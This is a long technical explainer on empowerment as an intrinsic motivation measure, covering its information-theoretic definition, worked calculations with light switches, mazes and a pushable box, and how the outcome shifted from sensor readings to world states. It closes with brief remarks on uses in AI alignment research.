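# Empowerment: control over future observations and control over the state of the world

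## What empowerment measures and the ideas it rests on

In many older cars, switching off the ignition drops the fuel needle to empty, though the amount of fuel hasn't changed. If the gauge is broken, the needle stays where it is even when the driver fills the tank. Most of the time the needle and the fuel level change together, so nobody has reason to ask which of the two an action has affected.

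Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what happens next. In this literature, an agent is anything that receives signals and acts, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program. Its empowerment is the most information, in bits, that its possible actions could carry into a specified later outcome. In the original version, from 2005, that outcome is the agent's own observation, meaning what its sensors report at the time. Later researchers often use the latent state instead, which is the full state of the world, including the parts no sensor reports. The two versions, called observation empowerment and state empowerment, can differ only when the sensors miss part of the state.

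*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes empowerment as an agent's ability to influence its observable future. In its example, a car with a full tank has more empowerment than a car with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) gives a different kind of case, such as a camera that classifies its own display and never sees the object its task concerns.

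### A motive without a task

Most artificial agents that learn by trial and error learn from an external reward, such as points in a game, which a designer has written for the task. Behaviour is intrinsically motivated when an internal score drives it instead. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) gives the example of a student who does mathematics homework out of interest rather than for the grade. Intrinsic motivation is useful for artificial agents partly because external rewards can be rare. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent scores only when it finds an object or gets out of a room, which takes a long run of correct moves. Until then, the external reward gives it nothing to learn from.

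Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 with an argument drawn from biology. Their paper, *Empowerment*, starts with a problem with utility functions, the formulas that tell an adaptive system which situations to prefer. Designers have to build and adjust a new one for every system and every task. Animals face the same problem, and a single wrong action can kill them. Natural selection acts on a finite and often small population, so deaths seem to provide too little feedback for a species to evolve the right response to each situation. Homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep variables such as body temperature or sugar level steady, does give guidance from moment to moment. But the variables worth keeping steady differ between branches of the animal kingdom, and evolution had to find each of them separately. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv supposed that organisms might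 also be guided by a more general score.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, set out three properties such a score should have. It should be local, so that an agent can compute it from the nearby effects of its own actions, without knowledge of the whole world. It should be universal, with one formula for every kind of body and surroundings, even for a creature that grows a new sensor. And it should be task-independent, with no goal or external reward in the formula. They give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. People reach that preference without working through their future life with and without it. Salge and colleagues infer that people rely on a simpler internal measure, a sense of being prepared, in place of survival prospects that nobody can calculate.

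The 2005 examples make the same point with scores that already exist in nature and society. A bacterium that feeds on sugar benefits from seeking high concentrations of it, a chimpanzee from rising in its group, and a person from having money in the bank. Each score is useless to the other two, but on this account all three provide options: sugar gives the bacterium time to reach new places and reproduce, rank gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets the person do more things. Klyubin and his co-authors found a purer case in the board game Othello. Other things being equal, a player with more available moves is better off, and strategy improved markedly once players discovered this "mobility".

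These analogies do not establish the hypothesis. Sugar is also food, so a bacterium would swim towards it even if selection had never favoured having options for their own sake. Salge and colleagues concede that neither their chapter nor the wider research yet makes a conclusive case that organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment.

Mobility must also be modified before it can be used outside board games. Two different actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions, so counting actions can badly overstate control. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a second paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives an extreme case: an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control. An agent that can reliably force the world into two states it can tell apart has two options. A useful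 score therefore has to count results and discount the unreliable ones, which requires a model of how actions lead to results and a unit to count in.

### The perception-action loop

The model consists of a latent state and the agent's actions, observations and memory. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2025) describes how these affect one another in a repeating cycle. The latent state produces an observation, and the agent updates its memory using this observation and what it already remembers. The memory determines the next action, which together with the current latent state produces the next latent state. For a driver, the latent state includes the fuel, the engine and the road, the dashboard and the view through the windscreen supply the observation, and memory includes yesterday's visit to the filling station. The 2005 papers use a simpler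 version without memory.

In this loop, an action affects observations only through the latent state, so an agent's control over its observations can differ from its control over the world. An action may change part of the latent state that no sensor detects, as with the broken gauge. Or it may change a sensor's reading by altering only a small part of the latent state, such as the circuit that powers the needle. Effects also take time to reach the sensors, so every empowerment figure depends on a horizon, the number of steps over which effects count.

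Because the loop is closed, a correlation between actions and observations does not by itself prove that the actions influence the observations. Drivers brake when the light is red, so a record of their journeys would show braking and red lights together, even though braking doesn't turn lights red. To isolate the effect of actions on observations, the calculation removes the link from memory to action and treats the agent as free to do anything its body allows. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

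### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Empowerment is measured in bits, a unit from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 for communication engineering. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome before it is observed. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and each doubling of the number of equally likely outcomes adds one more, so four outcomes have two bits and eight have three. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

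Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a fair coin toss decides the position of a light switch, and the lamp always follows the switch. A person in the next room who sees only the lamp learns the switch's position, so the mutual information between switch and lamp is one bit. If the lamp flickers regardless of the switch, seeing it reveals nothing about the switch, and the mutual information is zero. If a loose connection puts the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, at either setting, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits, because the fault leaves about 0.47 of the original bit uncertain.

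Now suppose the wiring is perfect but the occupant always leaves the switch on. The lamp is always lit, so the mutual information between switch and lamp is zero, even though the switch still works. Channel capacity does not depend on how the switch is actually used. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can produce, which is one bit for the working switch. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to the outcome.

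Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, compare three light controls that show what increases the capacity. A dimmer dial is more empowering than a two-way switch because it gives control over more levels of brightness. If a person could reliably set and tell apart eight levels, the dial's capacity would be three bits, compared with one for the switch. A dial that lands on a random brightness at each turn, like a wheel of fortune, is less empowering than the switch because the person has no control over which of its many levels comes up.

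### Potential influence, curiosity and learning

Empowerment is a capacity, so it measures what an agent could do, not what it does. A rich person who never spends anything still has the options that money provides. Similarly, an agent that maximises empowerment moves to situations where it could have influence, but doesn't need to use that influence. Klyubin and his co-authors sum up the policy as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Empowerment is lowest when an agent's actions make no difference to anything it perceives. Salge and colleagues treat that condition as equivalent to death, so maximising empowerment gives an agent a built-in aversion to dying.

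Curiosity is a different motive from empowerment, although the two are usually listed together as intrinsic motivations. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes information gain, a common form of curiosity, as driving an agent to act where it is uncertain of the outcome so that its model of the world improves, while empowerment reflects how much control the agent has. The two scores differ most sharply for a television showing static. Every frame is new, so a simple novelty-seeker may watch forever, a failure that researchers call the "noisy TV" problem. The static adds nothing to the agent's empowerment because the agent's actions do not affect it. Conversely, Salge and colleagues note that an agent with a great deal of control but little knowledge of its surroundings already does well by the measure of empowerment, though curiosity would still drive it to learn more.

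Yiu and colleagues hold that an agent which learns an accurate causal model of the world necessarily becomes more empowered, and that seeking empowerment improves the model in turn. This is true of the control an agent can actually use. Somebody facing a machine with unlabelled levers cannot get the result they want until they have learned which lever does what. But learning this doesn't change how the levers affect the machine, so a calculation based on the machine's true workings would give a novice and an engineer the same empowerment score. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the estimate it forms with its own, possibly poor, model.

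There is some evidence that people care about control for its own sake. Yiu and colleagues recall experiments from the 1970s in which researchers tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to a baby's foot, and three-month-olds learned to kick to move the mobile. In related studies, babies carried on after they had mostly stopped watching, glancing only briefly to check that the action still worked. They smiled and cooed when the effect depended on them, but not when it happened whatever they did. In Yiu and colleagues' own study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that made stars. One made the same size every time, another made sizes that depended on the slot the user chose, and the third made random sizes. When asked which machine they would keep for work, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the one with both variety and control. When asked which they would keep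 for play, 59% of adults still chose it, but the children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three, so children's preference seems to depend on the purpose.

Results on exploration are consistent with the same conclusion but don't establish it. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), players who explored more successfully also had higher empowerment. Success was less closely related to information gain, perhaps because a player can gain information by trying many actions that do nothing. But successful players also had more varied experience, so the correlation with empowerment may reflect variety rather than control. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), Kutscher, Keller and colleagues trained simulated fruit flies on 20 intrinsic scores, with no other reward, and compared them with recordings of nine real flies walking on a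 ball in the dark. DIAYN, a relative of empowerment, gave the best overall match. It trains a set of skills and rewards each for leading to sensory states that identify it. None of the four variants of empowerment proper that they tested matched the flies as well.

### Uses in alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed three uses for empowerment. The first is to penalise an agent for its empowerment, so that it completes a task without gathering more influence than the task needs. The second is to measure power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) argues that optimal agents tend to acquire power whatever their goals, so recognising an AI system that is amassing power requires a way to measure it. The third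 is to build assistants that raise the empowerment of the person they serve, which leaves that person more choice without the assistant first having to work out what they want.

All three concern influence over the world, and the definition of empowerment has shifted to match. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe empowerment as the capacity of the channel from actions to future states. They read the S in the 2005 formula as a state, but in the 2005 papers it stands for the sensor. This makes no difference in their model, which is fully observable, but the two capacities are different quantities for an agent that sees only part of the world.

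## How empowerment is defined and calculated

With S standing for the agent's sensor, the 2005 definition of n-step empowerment is:

empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

The current time step is t, and the horizon n is the number of actions the agent could take before the sensor reading used in the calculation. Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions beginning at time t, and aⁿ is one particular sequence, such as "left, left, wait". Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor's reading at time t + n, once the last action has had its effect. I is mutual information, measured in bits. The distribution p(aⁿ) gives each possible sequence a probability, and "max" means taking the largest mutual information that any such distribution yields.

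The channel is a table, p(sₜ₊ₙ | aⁿ), that gives the probability of each final reading after each sequence of actions. The agent's body and surroundings determine this table, so the search varies only how often each sequence is used. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent that has "free will" and can perform any sequence it likes. The table usually differs between starting states, so each state has its own score. The calculations below assume the starting state is known.

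Mutual information is the difference between two entropies:

I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ) − H(Sₜ₊ₙ | Aⁿ)

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the final reading before the agent's chosen sequence is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes the two terms as variety and control. A high score requires many possible observations and little randomness in them once the agent has acted.

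### Why the actions must be interventions

Filling in the table from observed behaviour can cause a large error, as with Section 1's driver, who brakes at red lights. If the light is red half the time and keeps its colour until the next step, the driver's record yields one bit of mutual information between braking and the light's next colour, the same as for a working light switch. If an experimenter instead decides when the driver brakes, regardless of the light's colour, red follows both braking and not braking half the time. The two rows of the table are then identical, so the mutual information is zero.

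Salge and colleagues adopt this interventionist idea of cause from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They note that recorded data can still supply the table if nothing influences both the action and the later reading, and the reading does not influence the action. A log of randomly chosen actions would meet both conditions. Mutual information alone cannot reveal the direction of influence because it is symmetric. An onlooker learns as much about the braking from the light as about the light from the braking. Klyubin and his co-authors point out that capacity does have a direction, because it assumes complete control over the input.

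### Counting outcomes when nothing is random

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one sensor reading, so the entropy of the reading given the sequence is zero. Empowerment is then the largest possible entropy of the reading, which occurs when all reachable readings are equally likely. If there are K reachable readings, they are equally likely when one sequence leading to each has probability 1/K and every other sequence has probability zero. Empowerment is therefore log₂ K, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

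The standard illustration is a maze on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. At each step the agent moves north, east, south or west, or stays put, and a move into a wall does nothing. Its sensor measures its position. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. Salge and colleagues give 5-step scores from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells to 5.52 bits in the best placed, or about 11 and 46 reachable cells. On an endless grid with no walls, the agent could reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. In a long corridor one cell wide, it could reach 11, counting five in each direction and the starting cell. Counting sequences instead of reachable cells would give 11.6 bits everywhere.

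The 5-step score depends only on what lies within five steps, but cells with high scores also tend to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent could therefore find central cells without a map of the whole maze. This works because the maze is much the same throughout. A large hall six steps away would not affect the 5-step score. With a one-step horizon, an agent in a tiny room can score as well as one in an open field if no wall is immediately beside it. At very long horizons, every cell scores the same because the agent can reach the entire maze from anywhere.

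### A noisy switch

Noise makes some of the variety useless. For the switch in section 1 that puts the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, the uncertainty that remains once the setting is known is:

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

If the agent uses both settings equally often, the lamp is lit half the time, so the first entropy is one bit and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. No other way of using the switch gives a higher value. If the agent chose "on" 70% of the time, the lamp would be lit 66% of the time, the first entropy would fall to 0.925 bits and the mutual information to 0.456 bits.

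*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent can bring about. For this switch, the effective number is 2 to the power 0.531, or about 1.4. It is less than two because the switch's two settings are not fully dependable.

Equal use is best here only because the fault affects both settings alike. Jung and colleagues give a case in which equal use produces a value that is far too low. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and one leads to a different state, so it effectively has two options. If it chose each action with equal probability, it would take the odd one about once in a hundred times, and the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. The maximum is one bit, which the agent would reach by using the odd action half the time.

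This distortion grows with the horizon. In a three-state example from the same paper, one state offers two actions with distinct outcomes, but many longer action sequences lead to an inescapable trap. If all sequences are equally likely, the effective number of outcomes falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps. With the best distribution it stays at 2, because redundant sequences that lead to the trap get no weight.

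### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

For most noisy channels, the best distribution over actions isn't obvious from the table of probabilities. It is usually computed with an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published in 1972. The algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results are easiest to distinguish from those of other actions.

A faulty lamp switch can illustrate how to calculate empowerment. The "off" setting always leaves the lamp dark, but the "on" setting lights it only half the time.

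1. Give every action (or sequence of actions) the same probability, here 0.5 each. Any starting values will do as long as none is zero, because the later steps only multiply probabilities and cannot revive a zero.
2. Work out how often each outcome occurs overall. The lamp is lit 25% of the time and dark 75%.
3. For each action, calculate how far its own outcomes depart from that overall pattern. The formula is d(a) = Σ p(s | a) × log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], where the sum runs over the outcomes s. For "off" it is log₂ (1/0.75) = 0.415. For "on" it is 0.5 × log₂ (0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂ (0.5/0.75) = 0.208.
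4. Average these values, weighted by the current probabilities. The result, 0.311 bits, is the current estimate of empowerment.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. "On" falls from 0.5 to 0.464.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimate hardly changes.

| Round | Probability of "on" | d("off") | d("on") | Estimate in bits |
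|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After one update | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit, both settings have the same d, so shifting probability from one to the other gains nothing further. Published versions of step 5 use the exponential function, which requires natural logarithms and gives the result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If d is in bits, the factor must be 2^d. In the 100-action example, a single update is enough. The odd action's probability of 0.01 grows by a factor of 100 to 1, the combined probability of the other 99 grows from 0.99 to 1, and rescaling gives each side a probability of one half.

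Calculating empowerment over more steps takes much more computation because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences over five steps and almost ten million over ten. In Jung and colleagues' version, the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Salge and colleagues describe one shortcut, "impoverished empowerment", which keeps only the few sequences that contribute most, extends those from where they end, and repeats.

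When quantities such as angles and speeds are continuous and there is no noise, every state gets the maximum score, because any two different pushes lead to at least slightly different results and so count as separate options. Jung and colleagues therefore added artificial noise, which limits how finely results can be told apart. With too little noise, every state still gets the maximum score, and with too much, the options become indistinguishable. They chose the amount by trial and error.

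A faster method treats the effect of small pushes as linear and the noise as Gaussian (bell-shaped). A procedure called water-filling then finds the capacity under a limit on the total strength of the pushes, by allocating more of that strength to directions where the effect is large compared with the noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this method with an explicit sensor, a matrix C that selects which components of the state count as the outcome. If C selects every component, the result is the empowerment of the full state. The designer's choice of C therefore determines whether the calculation gives observation empowerment or state empowerment.

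### From a score to a choice of action

The calculation produces both the empowerment value and the distribution over action sequences that attains it. This distribution is not a policy for an agent that seeks empowerment. For a perfect light switch, it gives each setting a probability of one half, so an agent that followed it would flick the switch at random. Klyubin and his co-authors say that such behaviour would put as much information as possible into the sensor. An agent that seeks empowerment only has to stay within reach of the switch. *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) makes the same distinction for simulated cars. The distribution covers the actions a car could take, but the car takes the action that leads to the state with the highest capacity.

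Empowerment gives each state a single number but does not specify an action, as Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) point out in *Efficient Empowerment*. The simplest way to choose an action is to look one move ahead. For each available action, the agent predicts the next state and calculates its n-step empowerment, then takes the action with the highest result. Suppose an agent in the maze could reach 24 cells in five steps after staying put, 20 after moving north and 31 after moving east. The scores are 4.58, 4.32 and 4.95 bits, so it moves east and repeats the calculation from its new position. If an action could lead to several states, the agent should average their scores, though Jung and colleagues saved computation by using only the predicted average state.

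In continuous settings, the agent can instead follow the slope of the score. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes the classical controller as a loop that estimates the empowerment of the current state, pushes in the direction in which it rises fastest, and repeats until the state settles. Both methods are short-sighted and can stop at a local peak. Karl and colleagues suggest using empowerment as the reward in reinforcement learning or adding it to an existing reward. Using it as the reward would let an agent accept a lower score now for a higher one later.

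Jung and colleagues used one-step lookahead to control a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly. With 3-step empowerment as its only goal, the agent swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, raised it and kept it balanced, in nearly the same way as a controller optimised for that task. Upright is the state from which a small push can send the pendulum furthest in either direction. The method also kept a simulated bicycle from falling and brought a two-link gymnast into a handstand.

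These results depend partly on the experimenters' knowledge of the task. For each system, they looked for the shortest horizon that gave the desired effect, and they gave the gymnast a "balance" action, designed with standard control theory around the handstand position. The experiments show that upright balance is a high-empowerment state under suitable settings. They are weaker evidence that an agent would behave the same way if the settings were chosen without knowledge of the goal.

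### Fixed scripts and feedback

In the original, open-loop definition, the agent commits to all n actions at the start, so the calculation can treat each sequence as a single action. In a closed-loop version, later actions can depend on what the agent has observed since the start. In a deterministic world, this feedback does not change empowerment over the final sensor reading, because the agent can predict every observation in advance. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that it would make little difference in most other settings either.

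When an agent has to correct for chance events, its empowerment can depend entirely on whether it can react to what it observes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a lamp's switch works normally or in reverse, and an indicator shows the result before the agent sets the switch. If the agent's action is fixed in advance, the lamp ends up lit half the time whichever setting was chosen, so open-loop empowerment over the lamp's final state is zero. An agent that looks at the indicator first can put the lamp in either state every time.

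Once actions respond to observations, ordinary mutual information is no longer a safe measure, since some of it comes from the influence of observations on actions. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two. Abel and colleagues define it as a sum over time steps:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Here Oᵢ is the observation that follows action Aᵢ. Each term is the information that the actions so far carry about the newest observation, beyond what earlier observations carried. By a conservation law, the mutual information between the two sequences equals the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to later actions. In the record of the driver who brakes at red lights, the whole bit of mutual information is directed information from observations to later actions.

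*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) compares the 2005 definition with two later ones that use directed information. Philippe Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the largest directed information from actions to observations that any agent could achieve, where an agent may react to everything it has seen. Abel and colleagues generalised this to arbitrary windows of time, so that it can measure, for example, the influence of actions 3 to 5 on observations 6 to 10. Their formula holds earlier events fixed, so if something before the window affects both the actions and the observations, the resulting correlation does not count as influence.

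These later definitions also change the channel's output from one final reading to a series of readings. The 2005 paper already allowed the final reading to be replaced by the whole sequence of readings, or even by the agent's later memory. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) keeps the final state as the outcome in its definition of empowerment, but its more general formulation lets the agent act during only part of a trajectory, so that effects have time to develop.

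Even without noise, the score depends on whether we count final cells or whole paths. On an endless open grid, five steps can lead to 61 final cells by 3,125 different paths, so counting paths raises the score from 5.93 to 11.6 bits. In a long corridor, there are 11 final cells and 243 paths, and the score rises from 3.46 to 7.92 bits. Counting paths gives an agent credit for having many routes to the same place, which makes sense only if the route matters.

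Ruiz-Serra and colleagues combine feedback with whole trajectories, which they measure as sequences of states. Their score is never lower than that of the open-loop or final-state versions over the same horizon, because the policies it considers include fixed scripts and the trajectory includes the final state. They call it the most generous measure of the influence an environment allows. The score is at most the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions.

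### Process empowerment

*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) allows feedback but keeps a single final reading as the outcome. It replaces the distribution over scripts with a set of rules, one for each time step, that give the probability of each action given the readings and actions so far. Process empowerment is the largest mutual information that any such set of rules can produce between the final reading and the entire history of actions and intermediate readings that led to it.

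The algorithm extends Blahut-Arimoto. It starts with random rules for choosing actions and calculates the probability of each history given each final reading. It then updates the rule for every time step, favouring actions that keep good control over the future and make the final reading easier to predict from the past. It repeats these two calculations until the rules stop changing.

The main test was a grid with a narrow bridge, three cells long, connecting a small area on the left to a large open one on the right. Water on both sides of the bridge was fatal, and at each step there was a 30% chance that wind would move the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The open-loop score dipped on the bridge because many fixed scripts ended in the water, so an agent that moved only to cells with higher open-loop scores would have stayed on the left. Process empowerment rose steadily across the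 bridge, since an agent that can see where the wind has put it can step back to the middle. Without wind the two scores were identical, as they should be in theory.

In a second test, a preset controller always pushed the agent right, towards a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, and the agent mixed these pushes with moves that raised its empowerment. Both versions of empowerment steered it around the obstacle when there was no noise. With a 20% chance of a random disturbance, only process empowerment did.

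A second lamp illustrates a drawback of process empowerment. This time the coin toss in the first step turns the lamp itself on or off, where the agent can see it, and the lamp then stays that way. The switch isn't connected to anything. The table compares the scores for the two lamps.

| Score | Switch randomly reversed, indicator visible | Lamp set by a visible coin toss, switch dead |
|---|---|---|
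| Open loop, final reading | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Directed information, all readings | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Process empowerment, final reading | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For the dead switch, the first reading predicts the last one perfectly, and process empowerment includes the first reading in the history. Process empowerment is therefore a full bit, even though the agent has no influence. Directed information is zero, because the actions add no information about the last reading once the first is known.

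Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their score includes the influence of noise in this way. They describe a purer version that excludes the intermediate readings from the measured influence but still lets actions depend on them, but they have no comparable algorithm for it. So some of the gap between the two scores on the bridge may come from gusts that the agent observed and did not correct.

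## Why the original definition stops at the agent's sensors

Counting an agent's options requires a rule for when two actions have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a reader who can turn the page of a book with either hand. The two actions have the same result if only the page that ends up visible counts, but different results if the reader's sensations along the way also count, because the reader sees and feels a different hand move.

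Their other example concerns influence that only somebody else can see. People can tell that they control their own hands, but a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can also make a particular neuron fire. If that patient never perceives any effect of the firing, directly or indirectly, the patient will never know about this control, and Klyubin and colleagues leave it out of the patient's empowerment. They define what an agent does "solely in terms of what it perceives", regardless of how much influence it seems to have from a "god's eye view" of the world.

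Indirect effects count toward empowerment if they reach a sensor within the horizon, as when the neuron makes a finger twitch and the patient feels it.

The argument draws on the psychologist James J. Gibson, who proposed that animals and people normally see places in terms of what they can perceive and do there, rather than as parts of a geometrical space that obeys Newton's mechanics. Gibson opposed using Shannon's information theory for perception, because it deals with messages and the world does not send messages. Klyubin and colleagues answer that the mathematics works without a sender who intends to communicate, and in their channel the sender is the agent anyway.

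Even when the definition stops at the sensors, the modeller must choose what the variable S includes. It can stand for all of an agent's sensors or only some, and for one final reading or a series. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as different actions if S is a series of readings, but as the same action if S is a single reading taken after both hands are back at rest.

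### The box experiment

Klyubin and colleagues tested the effect of the sensor in a simulated world. An agent on an endless grid has the same five actions as in the maze, and the horizon is five steps. With no box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the base-2 logarithm of the 61 cells it can reach.

They then placed a box in one cell and calculated the score for every starting cell nearby. In half of the conditions the box was fixed, and the agent could not enter its cell. In the others, the agent could enter the box's cell and push the box one cell further. The sensor reported either the agent's position alone or the positions of both agent and box.

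| | Agent does not see the box | Agent sees the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

A fixed box lowers the score by blocking the agent's way. From a cell beside the box, the agent can reach 58 cells instead of 61. It loses the box's cell and the two furthest cells in the line behind it, because going around the box takes two extra steps. Seeing the box adds nothing, because the reading stays the same whatever the agent does. Even without seeing the box, the agent could infer from its failed moves that something had changed.

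If the agent can push a box, its score depends on whether its sensor detects the box. Suppose the agent starts right beside the box and has two steps. It can end in 13 cells, so it scores 3.70 bits if it senses only its own position. But it can finish where it started either by waiting twice or by pushing the box one cell and stepping back. It can also reach the two cells on either side of the box's original position with or without moving the box. That makes 16 combinations of agent and box positions, so an agent that sees the box scores exactly 4 bits. Over five steps, the best starting cell allows about 221 combinations, or 7.79 bits.

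Salge and colleagues point out that seeing the box does not let the agent create any new states of the world. The agent can push the box to the same places without the sensor, which only lets it tell those states apart. Without the sensor, the agent's empowerment map is as flat as on an empty grid, even though it can still move the box. The box never affects where the agent can go, so the agent cannot detect it indirectly either, and a longer horizon would not help.

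State empowerment, with the positions of both the agent and the box as the outcome, would rise near the pushable box whether or not the agent could see it. In this experiment, state and observation empowerment differ by up to 1.86 bits. Observation empowerment can never exceed state empowerment, because the observation depends only on the final state. An agent that maximised state empowerment would go to the box, while one that maximised observation empowerment without seeing the box would have no reason to prefer any cell.

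### Controllability and observability

Control engineers treat influence and perception as separate properties of a system. *Minding the Cyber-Physical Gap* defines controllability as the ability to bring a system from any state to any other in finite time. A system is observable if an engineer can infer its state from its outputs. A radio-controlled boat in thick fog may be controllable even though its operator cannot observe it.

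Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as essentially a combined measure of what an agent can influence and what it can perceive, so the agent must perceive the same things that it influences. Suppose the boat's operator can control the boat but can see only the reading of a weather vane on the shore, which the operator cannot turn. The operator has no observation empowerment, because no action affects the reading.

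Empowerment is only loosely comparable to controllability and observability. In control theory, these are usually measured by counting dimensions, so a motor that barely moves a variable can add as much as a powerful one. Empowerment also reflects the strength of the effect. For a single channel with Gaussian noise, the capacity is half the base-2 logarithm of one plus the signal-to-noise ratio, so a ratio of 0.1 gives 0.07 bits and a ratio of 100 gives 3.33 bits. Observability also allows for outputs from several moments. A train driver whose only instrument shows the train's position can work out its speed from two readings, but n-step empowerment normally uses only one reading.

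*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) works out the connection for linear systems. Control signals and random noise drive the latent state x, and the sensor reports y = Cx plus its own noise, where the matrix C determines which parts of the state reach the sensor. The paper finds the capacity using the controllability Gramian, a matrix that records how strongly the controls can push the state in each direction in the time available. In the paper's example, lengthening the control signal increased the capacity only up to a limit, because the effects of earlier pushes gradually faded and only the most recent ones made much difference to the final reading.

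Tiomkin and colleagues call this quantity "control-to-state" capacity, although the formula ends at the sensor output y.

### How the observation became a state

In the earliest examples, it did not matter whether researchers said "observation" or "state". The sensor in the maze reported the agent's position, and nothing else in the maze could change, so the observation was the same as the state. This was also true of the pushable box when the agent could see it. Salge and colleagues define empowerment with a sensor reading as the outcome, but in explaining how an agent should choose its next move, they treat that reading as the next state of the world. A footnote limits the argument to fully observed states.

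Jung and colleagues take the substitution further. In their abstract, they write that empowerment measures only the influence that an agent's sensors can detect, but their formula uses the next state and has no separate sensor. The only remaining element of sensing is the artificial noise they add, which they say can represent limited precision in either actions or sensing.

One of their examples is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. The state includes the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination, which makes 500 states. The taxi's 3-step empowerment is higher where a passenger is waiting, because picking the passenger up changes the state. If the outcome were the taxi's position alone, a successful pick-up would look the same as a failed one, and the waiting passenger would make no difference to empowerment, just like the unseen box.

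Later work often defines empowerment using the state instead of sensor readings. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, describe empowerment as the channel capacity between actions and states. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) likewise uses the transition from one state to the next as the channel. This is convenient in reinforcement learning, where the standard model already gives the probability of each next state after each action. If the agent sees the whole state, adding a separate sensor variable to the formula would not change the results.

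Other researchers also defined empowerment using what the agent senses. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) state that influence adds to empowerment only if the agent can observe it. Their agents see only a square of seven by seven tiles, mostly in front of them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses the name "sensor empowerment" to avoid ambiguity, and counts only the final raw sensor reading. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the outcome combines the visible part of the state, including the agent's position, with an observation that depends on a hidden food source.

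All of these authors write about "empowerment", but they measure different things:

| Work | Description in words | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues | Influence the agent can perceive | A later sensor reading |
| Jung and colleagues | Influence the sensors can detect | A later state |
| Tiomkin and colleagues (2017) | Control-to-state capacity | A noisy reading of part of the state |
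| Massari and colleagues | Control over the agent's own sensors | The next sensor reading |
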